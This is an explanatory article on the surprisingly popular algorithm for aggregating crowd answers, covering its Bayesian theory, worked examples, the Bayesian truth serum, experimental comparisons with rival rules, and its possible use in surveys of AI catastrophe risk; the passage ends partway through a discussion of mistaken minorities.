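# The surprisingly popular algorithm for eliciting expert and AI judgments

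## How the method works and why it can beat the majority

The surprisingly popular (SP) algorithm combines many people's answers to a question into one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, published in *Nature*, as an alternative to majority vote, which picks the most common answer. The method needs no answer key and no record of who was right in the past, so it can be used on a single question, even one that nobody can check, such as a historical dispute. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote on the 490 questions in the original experiments. Researchers have since tried it on forecasts and on language models' answers.

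The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they remember that it is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania and infer that it is the capital. A minority say no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg, but the majority outvotes them.

The SP method asks each respondent for two things:

1. a vote, which is the respondent's own answer (yes or no);
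2. a predicted vote share, which is the respondent's estimate of the percentage of others who will say yes.

The analyst averages the predictions over all respondents, and the SP answer is the one whose actual share of votes exceeds its average predicted share. When Prelec and colleagues put the Philadelphia question to people at MIT, those who voted "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who voted "no" expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, the actual "yes" vote fell below it, and "no" became the SP answer. The people who voted "no" were an informed minority who knew the right answer and expected most others to get it wrong.

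SP can also select the majority's answer. In the same study, most people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The percentage who said yes was higher than predicted, so SP selected yes.

### Two questions with identical votes and confidence

An alternative is to ask people how sure they are and give confident votes more weight. This did not help with the Philadelphia question, because yes and no voters were about equally confident. The paper also uses two idealised examples to show that no rule of this type can be reliable.

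The model considers two possible worlds, one in which the statement is true (the yes world) and one in which it is false (the no world). Each respondent receives a private signal, meaning evidence that others may lack. The model treats this signal as the result of tossing a biased coin, with a different coin for each world. Respondents know the bias of both coins and the prior odds on the two worlds, but not which world is actual. Each respondent votes according to their own toss, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each world is and how others are likely to vote.

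For Philadelphia, let common knowledge favour yes by 7 to 5. In the yes world 20/21 of people would vote yes, and in the no world 2/3 would. A yes voter's probability that yes is correct is then

(7/12 × 20/21) ÷ (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

By the same calculation, a no voter is 5/6 confident that the answer is no. Each respondent predicts the yes share by averaging the yes shares in the two worlds, weighted by these probabilities. A yes voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 2/3 of people actually vote yes, and the average prediction is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%. The actual yes share of 67% is lower than predicted, so the algorithm chooses no.

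For Columbia, the prior favours no by 2 to 1, and 2/3 of respondents would vote yes if the correct answer were yes, compared with 1/6 if it were no. The votes and confidences are exactly the same as before, but the predictions differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Prior odds, yes to no | 7 : 5 | 1 : 2 |
| Yes votes in the yes world | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes in the no world | 2/3 | 1/6 |
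| Actual yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters in yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters in no | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes share that yes voters predict | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share that no voters predict | 5/7 | 1/4 |
| Average predicted yes share | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| SP answer | no | yes |

Majority vote returns yes for both questions. Choosing the answer with the most confident supporters returns no for both. Averaging everyone's probability of yes gives exactly 50% for both. Any formula that uses only votes and confidences must give the same result for both questions, so it fails on one of them.

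Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this point. Even if an analyst has infinitely many votes and everyone's correctly computed probabilities, each possible answer is true in some model consistent with those data. The proof builds the model by adjusting one quantity that the data leave open, the baseline frequency of each signal. This is how common the signal is on average over the possible worlds, weighted by the prior odds. The model fits the data if each baseline is proportional to the signal's observed share divided by the probability that its holders give to the chosen answer. With the numbers above, choosing yes gives a baseline of 1/3 for yes votes, which is the Columbia model, and choosing no gives 5/6, which is the Philadelphia model. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, describe the obstacle as an identification problem and stress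 that it remains even with only two possible states and an infinite crowd.

People's predictions of how others will vote provide the missing baseline. If a share f of the Philadelphia crowd votes yes, the average prediction is 5/7 + f/7, which is higher than f whenever f is below 5/6. For Columbia, the average prediction is 1/4 + f/4, which is lower than f whenever f is above 1/3. So in this simple model, SP chooses yes only if its vote share is above 5/6 for Philadelphia or 1/3 for Columbia, rather than the one half required by majority vote.

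### Why the right answer is more popular than predicted

For questions with two answers and any number of different signals, Theorem 2 shows that respondents will, on average, underestimate the vote for the correct answer unless everyone votes for it. The proof has three steps.

1. *The right answer gets more votes in the actual world than it would in the other world.* People vote for an answer when their probability for it passes some cutoff, ordinarily one half. A vote for the right answer is therefore evidence for it, and by Bayes' rule such evidence is more common in the world it points to. For Philadelphia, a no vote moves the odds on no from 5:7 to 5:1, a factor of seven. No votes are indeed seven times as common in the no world (1/3) as in the yes world (1/21).
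2. *Every prediction lies between the two worlds' vote shares.* Respondents do not know which world is actual, so each one averages the two shares. A weighted average of two numbers cannot fall outside them.
3. *The average prediction therefore falls short.* The actual share for the right answer is the higher of the two numbers. Only a respondent who is certain of the truth predicts it exactly, and everyone with any doubt predicts less.

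Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give a short version of the argument for two worlds and two signals, in which both groups' predictions lie strictly between the two possible vote shares. For Philadelphia the order is 2/3 < 5/7 < 6/7 < 20/21, and for Columbia it is 1/6 < 1/4 < 1/2 < 2/3. The average prediction therefore also lies between the two vote shares, however the crowd divides between the groups.

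The same argument holds with the worlds swapped, as McCoy (2018) points out in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20/21 of respondents would vote yes, more than anyone predicted, so SP would return yes.

### What the proof assumes

The model first assumes a common prior, meaning that all respondents start from the same probabilities and differ only in their private signals. This is a demanding assumption, because respondents must agree on the odds of each answer and also know how the vote would split if each answer were true. The analyst doesn't need to know any of this. Real people surely do something cruder, and the theory allows for some of that. Suppose respondents simply predict the split that would occur if the answer they find more likely were true. Those who vote for the right answer then predict its share accurately and the others predict too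 low a share, so the average prediction is still too low, as the method requires. Respondents who find the task too hard and guess 50:50 pull the result towards majority vote, and if everyone does so, the method picks the same answer as the majority. People who disagree about the prior odds are a harder case, which the theorem does not cover.

Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one respondent's signal doesn't help predict another's. Chen and colleagues give political opinion as a case where this is doubtful, because many people rely on the same few noisy news sources. A mistake in one of those sources would shift thousands of votes together, and the gap between actual and predicted votes could then reflect the mistake. Their method needs only a weaker condition, under which each person's signal may depend on those of a limited number of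 others but must be nearly independent of the rest.

The method also requires people's votes to depend on the evidence they receive. If the prior is so lopsided that people vote yes regardless of the signal they receive, the vote is unanimous whichever answer is correct, everyone predicts this, and neither answer is more popular than predicted. Schoenebeck and Tao avoid this problem in a mechanism of their own by asking how people's opinions have changed. In their example, a department is deciding whether to hire someone, and each member says whether an interview left them more or less inclined to accept the candidate. A member whose probability that the candidate is good rose from 10% to 30% would still vote to reject, but can truthfully report "more inclined", which shows that the interview evidence was favorable.

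Finally, the theorems assume an infinite number of respondents, so that vote shares equal their expected values. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents in finite groups of 6 to 1,000. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majority vote 86% of the time, while SP was almost always right in large groups and good, though imperfect, in small ones. In the Philadelphia model, the expected number of yes votes among 30 respondents is 20, and SP goes wrong only if 26 or more vote yes, which happens in roughly one panel in eighty. SP would need a far larger panel for a question where the two worlds produce similar votes.

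Even when every assumption holds, the method is guaranteed only to find the answer best supported by the respondents' evidence. It identifies which pattern of evidence the crowd is drawing from, but if that evidence is incomplete or misleading (say, everybody learned geography from the same faulty atlas), the answer that fits it best can be false. This limit matters most for questions about the future, where even the pooled evidence of all respondents may not settle what will happen. For such questions, the authors recommend making the limit explicit by asking which outcome is more likely given current evidence.

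### More than two answers

With two options, only one answer can be more popular than predicted, because the differences between actual and predicted vote shares must cancel. With three or more, several can. For example, an invented question has options A, B and C with prior probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The votes would divide 90:5:5 if A is true, 50:30:20 if B is true and 50:20:30 if C is true. If B is true, ideal respondents predict on average about 69% for A and 15% each for B and C. The actual shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, so both B and C beat their predictions. C does so because A gets fewer votes than predicted and some of the difference goes to C.

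Theorem 3 deals with this by replacing the simple comparison with a prediction-normalized vote. For answer k it is

V(k) = (share of votes for k) × Σᵢ [P(i | k) ÷ P(k | i)],

where P(i | k) is the share that voters for k predict, on average, for answer i, and the sum runs over all answers. The correct answer has the highest V. The formula looks odd, but by Bayes' rule each ratio in the sum equals the baseline share of i divided by the baseline share of k. The baseline shares add up to one, so the whole sum is just one divided by the baseline for k. V(k) is therefore the actual vote for k as a multiple of its baseline. In the invented example it comes to 0.7 for A, 2.3 for B and 1.5 for C, and B wins.

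The theorem also requires that there be exactly one signal for each answer and that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. The paper shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose the first of three answers is correct and three groups give it probabilities of 40%, 45% and 20%. The group at 45% is the best informed about the truth, but its members give the second answer 55% and vote for it. A rule that follows the best-informed voters would therefore choose the wrong answer.

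Lifting these conditions requires asking respondents for more information. Prelec and colleagues sketch a version that also collects each person's probabilities for all the answers. Chen and colleagues collect probabilities too, and ask some respondents what they expect the crowd's average probabilities to be. The analyst uses those replies to solve linear equations for the average belief that each possible state would produce, then picks the state that best matches the observed average. Their procedure works for any finite number of states, whereas they consider SP guaranteed to work only for two.

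### The Bayesian truth serum

Everything so far takes honest answers for granted. Thirteen years before the *Nature* paper, Prelec had used the same two questions to give people a reason to be honest. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which he published in *Science* in 2004 as "A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data", is a scoring rule for surveys in which no one can check the answers. It belongs to peer prediction, the family of methods that score a report by its statistical relation to other reports, without a known correct answer. A respondent who votes for answer k receives

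log (actual share of k ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares of k) + Σⱼ (actual share of j) × log (own predicted share of j ÷ actual share of j).

The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The second term scores the respondent's prediction of the vote, and is zero when the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. When the two terms are weighted equally, as here, all respondents' scores add up to zero, so respondents compete with one another for payment.

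In the Philadelphia example, with natural logarithms, each no voter gets about +0.61 and each yes voter about −0.31. Yes voters can still expect to do best by telling the truth, because they do not know which world they are in and think the yes world twice as likely as the no world. Given those beliefs, the first term averages about +0.01 for an honest yes and −0.55 for a false no. Voters whose evidence points to no can also expect to do best by telling the truth, since the first term averages about +0.32 for an honest no and −0.14 for a false yes.

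These calculations assume that the other respondents are honest too. Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying as long as everyone else answers truthfully and predicts as a good Bayesian would. If the others are joking, colluding or answering at random, the scores no longer favour honest answers.

BTS and SP use the same inputs for different purposes. BTS is a way of paying people so that they report what they believe. SP is a way of choosing an answer from those reports, and does not itself involve payment. McCoy proves that, for ideal respondents, the multiple-choice SP answer is the one whose voters have the highest average BTS score. An organiser can also combine the two methods by paying respondents according to BTS and then selecting the SP answer from their reports.

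The case for doing so is strongest on contested subjects. Someone who wants a particular option to win can submit a dishonestly low prediction for it, which makes its real support look surprisingly high. BTS penalises the false prediction, but presumably a payment deters only people who care more about the money than about the result. Schoenebeck and Tao drop payments and design a vote for people who care about the outcome. Their vote replaces the average prediction with the median and fixes in advance the predictions of anyone who declares an unconditional preference. With enough voters, no group can then gain more than a negligible amount by misreporting together. The proof assumes that the exact fractions of committed supporters and committed opponents among the voters are common knowledge, and Schoenebeck and Tao show that no mechanism can give such a guarantee without that assumption.

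## Experiments with people on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested SP on seven groups of respondents. Three groups, made up of 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton and 33 members of the MIT community, answered the same 50 true-or-false questions about US state capitals. Each question, like the Philadelphia one, stated that a state's largest city was its capital. Another 39 people, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 80 trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years of experience, judged from pictures whether each of 80 skin lesions was benign or malignant. The researchers knew the answers from biopsies. The last two groups, 20 art professionals (mostly gallery managers) and 20 MIT graduate students with no training in art, estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks.

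Counting each question once for every group that answered it gives 490 items. On these, SP made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0005). SP also had the highest Cohen's kappa in every study, which discounts the agreement a rule would get by luck, for example by calling every artwork cheap.

SP's advantage over methods that use confidence ratings is less certain. On the items for which respondents also rated their confidence, SP made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant. The paper reports 290 such items, although the three studies it lists as measuring confidence add up to only 210.

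### Capitals and trivia

SP cut errors by 48% on the capitals questions but by only 14% on trivia, probably because the trivia respondents made uninformative predictions. Such predictions make SP more likely to choose the same answer as majority vote. The trivia respondents' average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies.

The averages in the paper's supplement show roughly how large this effect is. If people who vote for an answer predict that it will get a share *s* of the votes, and everyone else predicts a share *o*, the answer is surprisingly popular when its actual share exceeds *o* ÷ (1 − *s* + *o*). The last column of the table applies this formula to each study's averages, so it is only a rough guide to any single question.

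| Study | Answer | Share predicted by its voters | Share predicted by others | Share needed to win under SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals (three groups) | true | 73% | 49% | 64% |
| Trivia | true | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| Skin lesions | malignant | 79% | 34% | 62% |
| Art, students | over $30,000 | 46% | 22% | 29% |
| Art, professionals | over $30,000 | 53% | 14% | 23% |

For trivia questions, SP was almost the same rule as majority vote. For questions about capitals, SP required nearly two thirds of the vote to choose "true", so it rejected many large cities that are not capitals.

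It isn't clear why the trivia predictions were so flat. The online workers took 17 seconds on average to give an answer, a confidence rating and a prediction, so they may have given the prediction little thought. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying for accurate predictions and prompting respondents to consider whether they might be in the minority, but they had not tested which way of asking works best.

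### How SP corrects a shared bias in art prices

The art study shows most clearly what SP does to a vote. Respondents placed each work in one of four price ranges and predicted what percentage of their group would price it above $30,000. Both groups strongly favoured the lower prices. This is reasonable for an individual, because most artworks are cheap and someone who doesn't recognise a work should take that into account. But because everyone makes the same allowance, a vote count includes it once per respondent, and it outweighs whatever each person noticed about the work itself.

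The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly calling a $100,000 artwork expensive, but the majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular (SP) algorithm lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%. SP would therefore classify a work as expensive if 30% of the professionals called it expensive, while majority vote would not.

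This removed the bias, so a work worth exactly $30,000 was about equally likely to be classed above or below that price. SP also separated expensive from cheap works as well as the best individuals in each group did. It still depended on someone in the group being able to judge prices. Only 5 of the 20 students could tell expensive works from cheap ones to a statistically significant degree, compared with 14 of the 20 professionals.

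### Choice of questions and size of samples

The 21.3% figure is a poor guide to how much SP would help on ordinary questions. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so the capitals questions are likely to produce the kind of mistake that SP is meant to correct. The trivia questions were also unusually hard for majority vote. The researchers used pilot surveys to pick 80 questions, of which the pilot majority had got 39 right and 39 wrong, with two ties. This is a sensible way to test whether SP can overturn a wrong majority, but in an ordinary quiz the majority would presumably be right more often, leaving SP fewer mistakes to correct.

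The 490 items also contain only 300 different questions, because three groups answered the capitals questions and two groups priced the same artworks. A quirk of one question could count two or three times, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they should. The groups were also small. The dermatologists were split into panels of 12 and 13, and each panel saw 60 of the images.

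Small studies can easily miss a real advantage of SP over majority vote. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies in which 30 ideal respondents answered 50 questions. SP was significantly better in 392 of them, and majority vote in none. Real respondents are not ideal, so a single study of this size that finds no difference is weak evidence against SP.

### Probabilities in place of votes

SP returns an answer but no probability that the answer is right. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, proposed a method that returns a probability. Each respondent gives a probability that a statement is true and predicts the average probability that others will give. The analyst averages the respondents' own probabilities, weighting each by the gap between that person's two numbers. In a model with a common prior, the gap is proportional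 to how far a person's private signal moved them from that prior, so better-informed people get more weight on average.

Suppose four people say 70% and expect others to average 68%, while a fifth says 10% and expects 60%. The simple average is 58%. The weighted average is 18%, because the fifth person's gap of 50 points outweighs the others' gaps of 2 points each. This is a good result if the fifth person is an expert but a bad one if they are a crank, and the method gives both the same weight if they report the same two numbers. Martinie and colleagues therefore expect the method to do better over many questions but do not guarantee that it will on any particular one.

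One experiment tested the method on 500 true-or-false statements adapted from US school science worksheets, with 100 statements at each of five levels of difficulty. After 41 people who admitted to cheating were excluded, 459 online workers remained. Each judged 100 statements, so each statement received about 90 judgments. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning that every forecast was perfect.

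Average probabilities are often too close to 50%, so a standard correction was used to push each result towards 0% or 100%. For example, it turned 70% into 89%. With this correction applied to every method, the new method scored 6.2 points higher than the simple average and 3.4 points higher (95% interval 2.5 to 4.5) than minimal pivoting, a rule by Palley and Soll that shifts the average probability away from what people predicted it would be. If the average is 60% and people predicted 70%, minimal pivoting returns 50%.

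The lead over the simple average grew to about 9 points on the hardest statements. On the easiest ones, where nearly everyone is an expert, the corrected methods did not differ significantly. The experiment supports asking people about each other's beliefs, but the comparison did not include SP, so it does not show that SP makes the best use of the replies.

### SP against its rivals

*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) introduced a version of SP based on confidence, which did better than the original on 500 problems. The paper's data also include a repeat of the capitals study with 89 new respondents. *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) used these data to compare SP with several other rules. Neither team includes any of SP's inventors, so their work is an independent check on the 2017 result.

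| Rule | Errors on 50 capitals questions | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability | 23 | 126 |
| Side with higher average confidence | 11 | 90 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| SP | 7 | 81 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Knowledge weighting, outlier-robust | 15 | 113 |
| Side that better predicts the crowd | 2 | 79 |

SP made 71% fewer errors than majority vote on questions about capitals and 29% fewer on science statements. The science figure is probably the better guide to ordinary factual questions, because the statements came from school worksheets and were sorted by grade, not by how often people get them wrong. On the easiest hundred science statements, SP made 4 errors and majority vote made 3. SP improved most on the middle hundred, where it made 15 errors and majority vote made 29.

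On the science statements, choosing the more confident side removed 24 of the majority's errors, while SP removed 33. Asking people how sure they are may therefore provide most of SP's benefit on questions where there is no popular misconception.

Knowledge weighting, by Palley and Satopää, chooses weights that make the crowd's predictions about itself as accurate as possible. Zhang and colleagues' own rule, in the last row, is simpler. It splits respondents into those who say "true" and those who say "false", then picks the answer of the side that came closer on average to predicting the whole group's average probability. The same idea works on the vote predictions in the Philadelphia model, where "no" voters predict a "yes" share of 5/7 and "yes" voters predict 6/7. The actual share is 2/3, so the "no" voters are closer and the rule correctly picks "no". On the science statements, the rule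 made 79 errors and SP made 81, a difference too small to matter.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their rule's assumption that people who know the answer are better at predicting what others think. On the capitals questions, each extra percentage point of accuracy in predicting others' answers was associated with a 0.81-point higher chance of being right. The relationship held even for the 33 states whose largest city is not the capital, where confidence had no detectable relationship with being right. It was weaker for harder science statements, falling from 0.85 at the easiest level to 0.57 at the hardest. This is a concern for using such methods on difficult expert questions, since the people with the right answer may have little idea how many others share it.

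Minimal pivoting did slightly better than SP on capitals and clearly worse on science. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) found that it always beat SP in its tests on forecasting data. Minimal pivoting is also more cautious. If the average probability is 80% and people predicted it would be 85%, minimal pivoting returns 75% and the answer stays the same, whereas SP rejects any answer whose vote falls even slightly short of its prediction.

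Two of SP's inventors, McCoy and Prelec, have built statistical models on the same idea. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reanalysed the original 490 items and got nearly the same answers as SP (a kappa of 0.9), with no significant difference. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (2023) presents a later model that supports statistical inference and can estimate each respondent's expertise when people answer several questions. The main benefit of these models is therefore the information they provide in addition to the answer.

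### Rankings

Some questions ask for an order, such as ranking four countries by population. The multiple-choice version of SP could in principle treat every possible ranking as a separate answer, but each respondent would then have to predict what percentage of people would choose each of 24 rankings. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues break the problem into pairs in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026). Four countries make six pairs, and the analyst uses ordinary two-answer SP to decide which country in each pair ranks higher.

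Respondents name only the answer or ranking they expect to be most common, and the analyst converts this into predicted percentages using two fixed numbers. In the paper's worked example, A belongs above B, but only 40% of respondents say so and everyone expects the opposite order to be more common. The analyst takes "more common" to mean 65% when the prediction comes from someone who put A first and 60% when it comes from anyone else. The average predicted share for A above B is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 40% = 38%. The actual share, 40%, is higher, so SP correctly ranks A above B. With 55% instead of 60%, the average would have been 41% and SP would have got the order wrong.

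So the choice of these two numbers matters a good deal. Hosseini and colleagues tuned them on 15 of their 60 questions and kept the other 45 for testing, but a footnote describes the reported errors as averages over all 60.

The questions covered countries' populations, films' box-office earnings and paintings' auction prices. The researchers recruited 720 Mechanical Turk workers and collected 20 responses to each question in each of six formats, only some of which asked for predictions. Individual votes were about as accurate as random guessing, which picks the wrong top item 75% of the time. The predictions were also no better than guesses, but SP did significantly better by combining them with the votes.

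SP did best when respondents ranked all four items and also predicted the most common ranking. In that format it beat six conventional voting rules, including the Borda count and instant-runoff voting, even though those rules had three times as many votes. For paintings, the hardest subject, SP beat all six rules at recovering the full order but not at finding the most expensive painting.

Asking for a single top choice and a ranked prediction gave significantly better results than asking for a ranked vote and a single predicted favourite, so the extra detail helped more in the predictions than in the votes. The two formats took respondents about the same time.

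## Forecasts of future events and judgments of AI risk

Somebody could already know the answers to the questions in the previous section, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows who will win next Sunday's football game. Some people may still have evidence that others lack, such as news of an injury, and SP could in principle use it.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, used SP to predict all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 season. Each week they paid 100 online workers to pick the winners and estimate how many others would agree. They used only the answers of workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week on average. SP seemed to beat majority vote by 174 games to 172.5, with ties counting as half. But a corrigendum reported a coding error and lowered the SP score to 170,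 so the majority did better.

One of their examples shows how SP can go wrong. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of respondents picked the Browns, and respondents predicted on average that 20% would. SP therefore chose the Browns, who lost. No week had more than 33 of these respondents, so the two-point gap was smaller than one person's vote.

In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020), Rutchick, Ross and colleagues repeated the football study with students. They also asked online workers about the 2018 US midterm elections five days before the vote. For professional basketball games, they asked fans from two Reddit forums and some students. Respondents took a quiz on the subject, so the researchers could compare people who knew a lot with people who only said they did. The last column of the table gives the score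 of FiveThirtyEight, a website that made forecasts with statistical models.

| Forecasts | Respondents | Majority vote | SP | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 football games (Lee and colleagues, corrected) | self-declared experts | 67.4% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| 216 football games (Rutchick and colleagues) | all | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| | high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races (Rutchick and colleagues) | all | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
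| | high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| | self-declared experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games (Rutchick and colleagues) | all | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

SP did best among people with demonstrated knowledge, but its lead was only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and they moved their significance tests to a supplement because the tests had little power to detect a difference. They also had to loosen their definition of an election expert, because 116 of the 309 respondents got a perfect score on the quiz.

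The poor result for self-declared election experts may be due more to their small number than to overconfidence. Only 32 people were in this group, and each forecast 25 of the 110 races, so each race received about seven votes, compared with about 26 from the high scorers. SP needs more than seven votes when the two possible vote shares are close together, as they probably are for a competitive election.

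### The case for asking about AI risk

AI risk means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. Prelec and colleagues compare SP with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Both let informed people override the majority, but a market needs a known outcome to settle its contracts, while SP needs only people's votes and their predictions of how others will vote.

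SP might also bring out knowledge that few people have. Someone who has worked with an unreleased AI model may know that it can do things most outsiders consider years away, and may also know that outsiders would disagree. The people who knew about Harrisburg were in the same position.

A question about whether AI will cause a catastrophe needs a probability threshold, because in a simple vote a person who puts the risk at 20% would vote no along with someone who puts it at 0.01%. Respondents could instead be asked a question such as "Given current evidence, is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 above 10%?" The two "worlds" of the theory are then two states of the evidence, one that justifies a probability above 10% and one that does not. SP is used to identify which state is actual, and its answer can be correct even if the catastrophe never happens.

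In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. SP requires both these answers and each researcher's estimate of the percentage of researchers who give at least a 10% chance.

Asking about several thresholds would give a range rather than a single yes or no, but the results may contradict each other. Suppose 30% of respondents say the risk is above 5%, while the average prediction of that share was 35%. Suppose also that 20% say the risk is above 10%, while the average prediction was 15%. SP would then give the result that the risk is above 10% but not above 5%. The probability-weighting method of Martinie and colleagues avoids this problem because it returns a single number.

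### A survey of what researchers think their colleagues believe

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, collected the two inputs the surprisingly popular algorithm uses, people's own answers and their predictions of others' answers. They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of active researchers would agree. Respondents chose the percentage from five ranges of 20 points each. The published results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years.

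The largest gap between actual and predicted agreement concerned scale. 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, using computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, while the average prediction was 47%. The survey did not use SP, but SP would select the majority's answer, "disagree", because it received 83% of the vote against a predicted 53%.

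SP would have made more difference on a related statement, that explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary to solve some important problems. Respondents split 50:50 but had predicted that far fewer would agree, so SP breaks the tie in favour of "agree". On both statements, SP selects the answer of those who doubted that scale would be enough. Language models have since improved far more than these respondents seem to have expected, which makes the SP answers look worse than they did in 2022. That doesn't show the answers were wrong, because later progress also came from new training methods, and the statement about scale covered only techniques established at the time.

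The survey also asked whether AI decisions could "plausibly" cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison. The word "plausibly" is also a problem for SP. Two people who both put the risk at 3% could vote differently, and neither would know how others interpret the word when predicting their votes. Specifying a numerical probability threshold would remove this ambiguity.

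### Reciprocal scoring

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants for their own forecasts and their predictions of others' forecasts. The tournament drew on reciprocal scoring, a method that rewards forecasters for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue for using this method when outcomes will be known too late to score forecasts against them.

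*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and be unbiased should do the same, because their own careful forecast is then their best prediction of the other team's median.

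Their model gives a forecaster two reasons to care about a forecast *f*: its distance from the truth θ and its distance from the average forecast *m* of the others. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²,

where α measures how much the person cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of the person's own estimate of θ and their expectation of *m*, with weights α and π. In the model, people have no prior opinion and each receives one unbiased signal, so the two quantities are the same and honesty costs nothing.

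Reciprocal scoring rewards people for matching others, while SP selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The difference matters when someone has evidence that others lack. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 20% risk, but the forecaster expects everyone else to average 4%. Under reciprocal scoring, the best forecast is 12% if the forecaster weights accuracy and the prize for matching equally, and 4% if only the prize matters. Under SP, the same person would vote "above 10%" and predict few such votes, and both replies would help the minority answer win.

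Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This should work for an obscure article, but it helps less with a company's confidential test results, which nobody on the other team can find, or with an argument that only one team finds convincing.

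A test of reciprocal scoring asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on actual accuracy. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). A third group's prizes were awarded at random. Median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring on actual accuracy. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as accuracy prizes can, at least on short-term questions with plenty of public data, which are very different from questions about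 an AI catastrophe.

Data from reciprocal scoring cannot be used directly in SP, because SP requires each person's prediction of the percentage of the group that will give a particular answer, such as a probability above 10%. A person who predicts that the group's median will be 3% believes that fewer than half its members are above 10%, but the share above 10% could be 5% or 45%.

### When a mistaken minority wins

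The main objection to using SP on AI risk is that it may reward any minority that others underestimate. Suppose respondents answer yes or no to whether the risk is above 10%. Of these, 80% say no and predict that 5% of respondents will say yes, while the other 20% say yes and predict 20%. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. The actual share is 20%, so SP selects yes, whether or not the minority is right. If each group's predictions stayed the same, SP would select yes whenever more than about 6% of respondents chose it.

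If respondents have a common prior and reason as the theory requires, every prediction must lie between the share who would answer yes if yes were correct and the share who would answer yes if no were correct. If no were correct, the actual share of 20% would be the lower of the two, and nobody could predict less than 20%. But the majority predicted 5%, so the minority's answer, yes, must be correct.

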